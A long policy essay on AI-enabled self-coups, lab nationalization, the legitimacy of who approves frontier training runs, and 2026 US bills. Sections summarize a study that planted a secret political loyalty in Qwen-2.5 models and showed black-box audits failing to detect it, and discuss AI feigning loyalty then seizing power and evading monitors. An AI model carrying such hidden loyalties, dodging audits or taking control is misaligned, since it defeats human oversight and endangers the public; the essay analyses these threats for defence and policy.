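A president who took over a laboratory by force would need people who knew how to run it. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argued in March that nationalization would hand the lead to competitors, because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software projects. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* adds the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never fully write down. A government that seized the weights, code and chips might still not know why the last three training runs had failed.

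In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board reinstated him within five days. Employees might also resist a president by threatening to leave, although the OpenAI employees were helping a chief executive overcome the board that was supposed to supervise him.

How much the government would need the staff depends on what it wanted to do. Keeping a finished model running would take engineers and data-centre operators, whom cloud companies already employ. Changing what the model refuses to do takes more skill, but perhaps not many people. In 2026 two researchers, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger, put a hidden loyalty into an open model with 32 billion weights, though frontier models are much larger and their developers guard them better. Training a stronger successor would be the hardest task,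 because it still depends on the researchers' ideas.

AI is reducing the dependence on laboratory staff. In June, Anthropic reported that an internal version of its Claude Tag tool produced 65% of its product team's code (quoted in thezvi, *AI #174*). Writing code is only part of research, and people still have to decide what to build. But if AI eventually made those decisions too, a government could seize a laboratory and lose very little when the staff quit. Employees would then be unable to stop the work by refusing to do it, just as control over successor training became most valuable.

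### Reasons to doubt the theory

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself prove that a catastrophe or a permanent loss of control will follow. A convincing account must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail.

The armed forces are one means of keeping an executive in power. Davidson concedes in his AXRP interview that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too. Soldiers would therefore resist an illegal order from the president as long as people do most of the fighting. Replacing them with machines would take factories, raw materials and years of purchasing decisions that Congress and military officers would see. Better software could speed up drone design much more than drone manufacturing.

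But a plotter might not need to replace the whole army. Davidson thinks it could be enough for a tenth of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the president, if the others were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The gradual route, through selective prosecutions and a captured election commission, doesn't require autonomous weapons, so the loyalty of soldiers is a weaker defence against it than against a sudden coup.

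Rivals might also catch up before a leader could use the advantage. After the export order, Fortune (2026) reported that more companies were considering openly available models as a fallback, and that the most capable of these were Chinese. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could also use them. For a self-coup, the important comparison is therefore between the president's AI and the best AI that domestic opponents can get, wherever it comes from.

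Experts disagree about the size of that gap. Schneier and Sanders put open and Chinese models only a few months behind the leading American companies, but Ball, quoted in *AI #172*, thinks the gap is wide and still growing. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggests it could keep growing because the leading companies can use their best models to build better ones, spend the revenue on more chips and stop competitors from doing the same. A model that is months behind may still be good enough to check a legal argument or expose propaganda, but it would help less against an attack that only the newest model could carry out.

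Some of the same dangers arise if companies keep control. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's help with frontier AI development in ways users could not see, according to the release notes quoted by Evans (2026). It later switched to less controversial methods. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. A chief executive who did this could gain the same kind of head start that an approval office could. But a chief executive does not command an army or police force, and would have to gain control of one before the state intervened.

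The AI might also disobey the person trying to use it. A leader planning a self-coup would need thousands of systems to act together, possibly without a rehearsal, and current models sometimes ignore their operators' intentions. This could discourage a cautious leader, but Forethought warns that a leader might attempt a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal. The coup could succeed, and the AI could then take power for itself.

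None of these objections rules out a self-coup, but they make a sudden takeover by robots much less likely in the near future than a gradual one, in which a leader uses better AI to win a series of political and legal fights.

### Training AI to follow the law

Human officials can refuse illegal orders, and AI that replaces them could be trained to do the same. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to. They worry especially about governments, which could otherwise replace law-abiding officials with "AI henchmen". They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

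Training AI to follow the law would work best when the law is clear. An AI soldier should be able to recognize that it may not arrest legislators for voting the wrong way. In a constitutional crisis, however, the president, the courts and Congress may each claim the law is on their side. A leader could also break a coup into tasks that look harmless, such as drafting an emergency proclamation or listing judges' home addresses. Some dangerous acts may not be illegal, and Forethought gives the example of adding a hidden loyalty to a model.

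Somebody would also have to decide how the AI interprets unclear rules. If it followed the intentions of the people who wrote them, those people would gain enormous power, especially if the text did not reveal all their intentions. If it deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relied on its own reading, a clever lawyer might find a loophole. Forethought considers all three approaches and recommends testing models and their rules against a huge number of strange and controversial cases before deployment. Testing would find many mistakes, but it would not settle whose interpretation is final.

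Companies have begun to write similar rules. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, forbids Claude from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. The document explains that past seizures of power needed the help of many people, and that Claude should refuse to help, as those people could have.

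The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialized models that do not fully fit it, which could include the ones that matter most for a self-coup. A government can also press a company to remove restrictions. On paper, the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause would still permit a rule against helping with an unlawful seizure of power, but the executive's lawyers would be the first to judge whether a seizure was unlawful.

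There is little published evidence on whether models would refuse to help with a coup. Claude's refusals in government work show that a trained refusal can withstand an official request, but not that a model would refuse to help with a coup disguised as routine work. Forethought therefore recommends that developers also keep records of how people use their models and review those records later, because a pattern may be visible only across many conversations. Inside a government project, the reviewers would need protection from the leader they were investigating.

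### Looking for hidden loyalties

Auditors could check a model before a government used it. To test how well such checks work, Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit the politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

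The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. A normal user would therefore be very unlikely to notice it.

The researchers tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through conversation alone, including direct questions and prompts that began the model's answer for it. They made 30 attempts with each method on each model. No attempt succeeded when the auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what triggered it. Once the auditors knew which politician the model favored, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. An automated auditing agent also failed to distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it had similar information.

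Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI model read samples of the training conversations and rated how worrying they were. It identified planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it became less precise as their share fell. An auditor who can read the training data therefore has a much better chance of detecting tampering than one who can only talk to the finished model. An executive that controlled a project could deny auditors that access by classifying the data.

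The models were small and had one narrow loyalty, so the exact rates may not apply to frontier systems. Even without the special training, the smallest model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of conversations when the automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger. A model can fail to refuse political violence just because its safeguards are weak, and an auditor may mistake that failure for loyalty.

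Developers can make tampering harder. Forethought recommends giving different teams control of different stages of training, having several people review the code, and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint. But the fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that somebody added earlier, and reviewers who depend on AI to read the code may miss what the AI conceals. The rules would also have to bind the head of the project, since that person has the most opportunity to tamper.

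### Several suppliers and equal access

A military that bought AI from several independent developers would be less vulnerable to one disloyal model. The systems could monitor one another, and no single supplier could take over all of them. Forethought also proposes dividing command among many officers, so that nobody could direct enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. It suggests that judges might be able to veto unlawful orders, and that people should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

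Some of these ideas already have partial support in US policy. According to *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to adapt technology from several vendors. It also directs them to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off a system during an operation. It would also prevent the supplier from switching off a system that a president was using against Congress, so any off-switch would have to belong to someone else in the government.

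Having several suppliers offers little protection if they all depend on the same office for permission to train. That office could require each of them to remove the same refusals from its models. The suppliers could also share a weakness if they all used one developer's model to design their systems. Independence would require different underlying models and at least one supplier that could survive losing the executive's favour.

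Congress and the courts could also have their own access to frontier AI. Forethought recommends that legislators from all major parties get the same access as the head of state. A congressional committee could then use AI to examine a president's legal claims, and a court could check technical evidence without relying on the agency it was judging. Congress and the courts would need their own computing power, because a president with a million copies of a model would have a large advantage over a committee with ten. They would also need a model that the executive had not trained or selected, because one that it had could be secretly loyal to the president.

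A determined leader could try to remove all these safeguards, but Forethought argues that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone. For example, a government cannot unilaterally rewrite a supplier's contract, and legislators with their own access to AI would resist losing it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of this argument, since the government could not force the company to accept new terms but could punish it for refusing.

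Forethought also argues that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if it were possible to remove them. That seems plausible for a president who drifts towards unlawful power during a crisis. But a president who planned a self-coup from the start would probably try to weaken the safeguards first, while each change still looked like an ordinary decision about procurement or security.

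## Whether governments have a better claim to decide than companies

A president and a chief executive could both misuse control over successor training, but somebody has to decide which runs go ahead. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic having any say over how the military used the company's model, partly because nobody had elected the company. That objection concerns political legitimacy, which is roughly the moral right to exercise power over people. Elected governments have a better claim to legitimacy than companies, but they lose much of that advantage when a president decides alone and in secret.

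### Where a right to decide comes from

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, calls a government legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding political power. He defines political power as the attempt to be the only one who makes, applies and enforces laws in a territory. AI companies do not attempt this, so on his definition they would seem to need no legitimacy.

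In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, defines power more broadly to include any ability to substantially affect other people's lives, options or beliefs when they cannot do the same in return. A developer that starts a dangerous training run exposes people to a risk they cannot decline. By deciding what the finished model will refuse to do, it also sets rules for millions of users. Companies therefore have to justify their power too, although Lazar thinks the state faces the most demanding test because more is at stake when it governs.

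A legitimate decision can still be a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) notes that John Rawls, among others, thought legitimate institutions could be unjust. An official might use a legitimate power to refuse a training run that was safe. Blocking a dangerous run might also prevent a disaster even if the official had no right to block it.

Philosophers have traced legitimacy to several sources, including consent. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody could come under another person's political power without agreeing to it. David Hume later replied that most states began in violence, without the consent of the people they ruled. Buchanan bases legitimacy on democracy instead, in which every citizen has an equal say in who holds power and in the most basic laws. People who vote for the losing side have not agreed to the result,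 but their votes count as much as anyone else's.

Another source is fair procedure. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the powerful should have no more power than they need for a justified purpose. They should follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat similar cases alike, and let anyone they decide against see the reasons and reply. The public or its representatives must also be able to challenge the decisions and replace those who make them.

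Good results can also support a claim to authority. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. A developer could use this argument, because its researchers understand their model better than any official does. But Buchanan points out that an expert in car repair has no right to exercise power over anyone. Expertise is a good reason to consult a developer's researchers, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

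The last source is accountability to the people affected. In the lectures *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015) and the book *Private Government*, Elizabeth Anderson compares employers to governments whose subjects can neither elect nor remove their superiors. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government‘* quotes her definition of private government as "arbitrary, unaccountable power over those it governs". She writes about the workplace, but the problem is worse outside it, because an AI researcher who objects to a training run can look for another job, while the people it might harm cannot opt out of the risk.

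### The case for the state

Only a state can make every developer in its territory follow the same rule. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves, and were asking governments to act.

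Markets also give companies too little reason to be careful about the largest risks. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, argues that markets deal badly with dangers to national security and democratic stability because much of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a training run would earn its developer $10 billion but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the run isn't worth the risk to society unless other people gain at least $40 billion from it. But the owners of a company worth $850 billion can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $850 million and they would expect to profit by going ahead. A government that answers to everyone who might suffer the damage has more reason to count all of it.

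Voters can also remove a government, and courts can review what it does. Lazar illustrates the difference with the phone apps that warned people of exposure to COVID-19. Apple and Google chose a design that protected privacy but could not support the manual contact tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance. He objects that two companies made the choice for everyone, when it belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

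The leading developers accept much of this argument. In a June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, OpenAI wrote that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation and that democratic governments must set the rules. It added that the US government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no company can match. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) replies that the government still lacks the model access, testing methods and technical staff it would need. That is a reason to build up the government's capacity, but until that happens, officials will depend on the companies they are supposed to judge.

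In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues against leaving the companies to supervise themselves. Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer, much as government supervisors do in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and fines back them up. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply for those jobs, while the money to match Anthropic's salaries would probably come from people with a large stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's accounts before it collapsed.

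METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that invited evaluators can be more independent than Karpf expects. His main point still holds, because a company can ignore the evaluators' advice or withdraw the invitation. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf prefers tougher government enforcement, including by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC works under laws that Congress wrote and courts interpret, so his argument does little to support a president who acts alone.

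In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth and Judge Katsas both held that such choices belong to the government and not to a supplier. Their argument is strong for the use of force, since voters hold the government responsible for what its soldiers do. But Anthropic was only refusing to sell on certain terms. Lazar accepts that people may make some choices for themselves even when those choices affect others, and declining a customer is closer to such a choice than to governing. The state has a stronger claim to overrule a company that wants to start a run endangering everyone.

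### Why winning an election is not enough

An elected president has authority to govern, but not unlimited authority. Buchanan argues that citizens need an equal say in the most basic laws as well as in who holds office. An election can give them an equal say in who holds office without giving them one in those laws. The Center for American Progress points out that Trump campaigned in 2024 on repealing President Biden's AI order. But his voters had little reason to think they were choosing the person who would decide which AI models the public could use.

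Defenders of executive power could answer that voters never approve government decisions one by one. Buchanan agrees it would be unrealistic to give everyone an equal say in every administrative rule, and admits that no theory clearly separates basic laws from details. But the power to permit even a single training run is much closer to a constitutional question than to a detail if the resulting model could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. One election victory is a weak basis for that power.

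Secrecy further weakens the president's claim. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables. The computer tells only those it picks and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger claims to be a constable and orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot confirm the claim even if it is true, so Lazar concludes that the town has given the constables no authority. Similarly, if the rules for delaying a model are secret, a developer and the public cannot tell whether an official who delays one has the authority to do so.

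Officials can meet this requirement without publishing every test result. Lazar allows the powerful to explain how they make decisions in general, rather than explain each one, as long as a reasonably competent citizen could tell whether they are using their power properly. The administration's August framework doesn't meet this standard because its rules are unpublished. The Center for American Progress also worries that officials could secretly demand unconstitutional control over a model's output before allowing its release.

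Bringing a project into government can also leave it without an independent regulator. A government can tax, fine or break up a private developer, and people the developer harms can sue it. If the government ran the only frontier project, it would be regulating itself. People can sue the US government for damages only where Congress allows it, and Congress has excluded most claims about officials' policy judgements. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it was supposed to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

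Congress and the courts would still be independent of a state AI project, but secrecy would make it harder for them to check it. The danger is smaller when a public laboratory has competitors, because outsiders can compare its model with private and foreign ones. Schneier and Sanders mention that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs, and none of those countries has a monopoly on the technology.

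A close partnership between the executive and a few companies could combine the faults of both. During the Pentagon dispute, Fortune (2026) described a long-standing fear of "industrial capture", in which AI safety depends on the incentives and rivalries of a small group of corporate leaders who work closely with governments. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July that widely available AI would protect against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. Wide access would make it harder for any one person to dominate the rest, but it would leave nobody able to stop a dangerous training run.

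### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued about whether people should keep making such decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited an interview in which Amodei said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

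Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stood by its story. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, writes that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei.

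Supporters of a handover, as Mills describes them, reason that once AI can protect people better than any human, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. This argument relies on good results alone. It works fairly well for self-driving cars, because passengers can decline the ride and elected governments still make the traffic laws, but it works badly for government, which people cannot opt out of. Amodei gave the same answer when he said that society should never sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency or security. The objection would also apply to a president or chief executive who claimed to know best.

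Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to the approval of a successor model. An official might ask the current model to test its successor, inspect the code and draft the safety report. These are all tasks, but an official who cannot check the work is only signing the AI's decision. Developers already depend heavily on AI, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision when AI is used to build its successors, and thinks this use may need to be limited. Lazar's standard suggests judging that supervision by whether the responsible official could explain the decision to the public without simply repeating what the model said.

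### Whom the public trusts

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a government has the right to rule. Surveys can measure that belief, but people may be wrong about whether a government has the moral right to rule.

The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults in August 2024 how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. About 62% had little or no confidence in the government, and 59% had little or no confidence in the companies.

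The three-point gap is a poor guide to which of them people would choose. Someone might expect the government to regulate badly and still want it to have the final say. The questions also concerned two different jobs, and "government" could have meant the president, Congress or an agency. Opinions may also have changed since the 2024 survey, which came before the Pentagon dispute and the June export order. A more useful poll would describe a risky training run, name the possible decision-makers and ask who should be able to stop it.

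### Four possible holders of approval authority

The table compares a company board, a president acting alone, an agency working under a statute, and a legislature that votes on approvals itself on the four sources of legitimacy. It assumes that the agency has published criteria and that developers can appeal.

| | Company board | President alone | Agency under statute | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
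| Equal say through elections | Poor: shareholders vote, usually by number of shares | Mixed: voters choose the president but may never have approved the power | Fair: elected lawmakers define the job, but officials are unelected | Good: elected members vote in public |
| Fair procedure | Poor: the company can rewrite its own rules | Poor if the criteria are secret | Good: public rules, written reasons and appeals | Mixed: open debate, but no right to a hearing for each developer |
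| Good results | Mixed: expert and quick, but profits from going ahead | Mixed: quick and well informed, but able to favour allies | Fair: can build expertise, but may lack staff | Poor for single runs, better for general rules |
| Accountability to those affected | Weak: mainly to shareholders, courts and regulators | Mixed: to voters, Congress and courts, but weak under secrecy | Fair: to courts, Congress and the president | Good for citizens, through elections |

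A company's board has the advantage of knowing the model, and it can stop a run immediately without proving anything to a judge. But its members have a financial reason to continue. Schneier and Sanders note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance structures are supposed to put the companies' missions ahead of profit, but doubt that they do in practice. Even a board that took its mission seriously would be choosing risks for a public that has no vote.

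A president can act quickly and has access to intelligence, which is valuable if a model is about to cause serious harm. But the president's accountability to voters depends heavily on timing, since a training run may last 90 days and the next election may be up to four years away. A president in a second term cannot lawfully run again, so voters can punish only the president's party. Because of the risk of a self-coup, even quick, well-informed decisions could have very bad results.

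An agency's main strength is its procedure. Khan points out that US agencies must normally consult the public before changing binding rules, and must give reasons for each change. Consultation makes it harder for companies to influence the rules in private, and predictable rules let developers plan ahead. Agencies are weaker on capacity. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which incidents counted. Terms such as "loss of control" could take even longer to define, because researchers do not agree on how to measure them. An agency that depends on developers for its methods may also come to see risks as they do.

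An agency can also lose its independence. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, the agency Karpf wants to act more forcefully. If a president can replace any official who disagrees about a training run, leaving the decision to an agency will be little different from leaving it to the president alone.

A legislature has the best claim to decide whether anyone should hold approval authority and on what terms. But it would be a poor judge of individual training runs, because most members lack the expertise and a run might end before they finished debating it. The US Constitution also forbids Congress to punish a named person or company by statute, although Congress can sometimes single out a company for other reasons.

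A legislature can make a rule with a strong democratic basis and still depend on the executive to carry it out, as Congress did with its law against TikTok. In April 2024 it required the app's Chinese owner to sell it within 270 days or lose access to the American market. That deadline alone was three times as long as a 90-day training run. The courts upheld the law, but Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement.

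None of the four is accountable to foreigners, who might suffer as much as Americans if an American model caused a catastrophe. Foreign customers can stop buying from a company, but that gives them little influence over a training run. An international agreement could give other governments a say, although people under unelected governments would still have none.

In the United States, an agency that applies criteria set by Congress, and whose decisions courts can review, has the best claim to decide. Because the president can act quickly, there is also reason to add a temporary presidential power to halt a run or a release. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Lazar thinks a good enough result can sometimes excuse the use of power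 without proper authority, but only if no less objectionable method would achieve something comparable. This suggests that a president could stop a dangerous run overnight, but would lose that excuse as soon as the agency or a court could take over the decision.

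## Laws that would grant an approval power and limit it

Congress has not created an agency that can approve or refuse a training run. In 2026, two developers and several members of Congress proposed laws that would be steps toward one. The proposals differ on who would decide and whether that person could stop anything, and none clearly covers AI that the government trains for itself.

### Amodei's five principles

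The broadest power appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an early outline for legislation with five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or a training run.
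- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- An agency would block the training or release of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei's outline would let the government block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", according to the text quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret, but the outline leaves Congress to write most of that process. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) calls the result close to a licence to train, because the agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was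 imminent.

The waiting period works differently. A developer may finish the new model, but its capability researchers have to keep working with the old one. The progress lost in each generation is roughly:

days lost = days waited × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

If the new model would let researchers work 25% faster, they would lose 12 days of progress during a 60-day wait and about three during a 14-day wait. If it would double their speed, they would lose 30 days and seven days, respectively.

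These losses add up over several generations, and a late model also delays its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the group's own modelling, so their rough agreement is little evidence that the modelling is right.

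Who can change the wait matters more for the concentration of power than how long it is. Amodei would let an agency extend it substantially. If the agency could extend it for one company at a time, it could give that company's rivals a head start. Congress could prevent this by requiring the same wait for every developer. It would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a developer could train a series of improvements that were each too small to trigger the wait.

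### What Anthropic does voluntarily

Anthropic has started to follow parts of the outline. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Parekh adds in a companion post that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

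These delays probably gain little time. Lifland's median estimate is that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped for 14 days each time, the waits would total only 84 days.

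Lifland sees some value in practising a short wait before a law requires a longer one. OpenAI has also disclosed that it paused training of its most capable models in September. According to Parekh, OpenAI's leaders now propose shared limits on how capable AI becomes, with no government role or enforcement. Either company can end its own pause at any time.

### OpenAI's blueprint and three House bills

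OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The developer would also write its own public safety report and could redact security details and trade secrets.

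The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid coverage by moving work out of pretraining. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a licensed auditor every six months. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The auditors' full reports would go to the center, which would publish only summaries.

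The draft's main penalty is a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A violation lasting a 90-day training run could cost $90 million, which a company worth hundreds of billions could easily afford. But the attorney general could also ask a judge to order compliance, so a court might stop a training run that the developer started even though its framework ruled it out. The government would have to convince the judge first, which protects a developer much better than a right to sue after an official has acted.

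Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties. The bill keeps the audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*.

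Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

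| | Amodei's outline | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A qualified agency | The developer, after a federal evaluation | The developer, or a judge if the government sues | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Standard | Unacceptable risk to the public | "Severe risk", undefined | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | A risky action the developer did not intend |
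| Timing | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which the agency can extend | Release if the evaluator is late | Audits every six months | Emergency order | Emergency order |
| Challenge | A defined administrative process | Little to challenge, since nobody can block a release | The government must go to court first | Ordinary federal lawsuit, unless the bill changes the rules | Ordinary federal lawsuit, unless the bill changes the rules |
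| Disclosure | Serious incidents | Safety reports with redactions | Frameworks, model reports and audit summaries | Model reports and incidents | The release announces no public report on each order |
| Government projects | Addressed to companies | Addressed to companies | Lawful federal activity excluded from the risk | Doubtful | Addressed to developers |

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. When Stan wrote in September, the senators had published no text and were still debating how much power the government should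 have.

A much stricter bill from Senator Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A permanent ban leaves officials less room to favour one developer than a permit system does. But someone would still have to decide which systems counted as superintelligent, and the president can dismiss a Cabinet secretary at will.

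### Models the government trains for itself

The Great American AI Act draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks "from lawful activity of the Federal Government." The draft also defines a frontier developer partly by revenue, which a government laboratory may not have. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act uses a broader definition that covers any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has begun training a frontier model. A company working for the Pentagon would probably qualify, but a laboratory run by the Pentagon might not.

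This gap could make an approval law dangerous, because a president could use the law to hold back private developers while a federal project continued without an audit. Nuclear law has a similar gap, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors but does not regulate most of the government's nuclear weapons work.

Congress could require federal projects to meet the same standards as private ones, with cleared auditors reporting to the courts and to both parties in Congress. It could also bar the government from gaining an advantage while a company is suspended, for example by requiring a comparable federal run to pause too. A president would object that this gives China time, and Congress might well agree. But without a rule like this, the official who stops a private run could be working for the company's main competitor, the federal government.

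### Written standards and public reasons

A written standard limits an official only if applying it can require a decision the official dislikes. The Great American AI Act draft sets a fairly clear threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. But its test for a developer's precautions is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an official could choose whether to count a possible cancer cure among the benefits.

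The Kill Switch Act's trigger is vaguer. The Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). Current AI agents do unintended things fairly often, so an official might be able to find grounds to act against almost any developer and choose which one to stop.

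Precise standards go out of date, and better algorithms would soon let developers build equally capable models with less computing than the draft's threshold. The draft requires the center's director to recommend new definitions every year from 2028, but they would take effect only if Congress enacted them.

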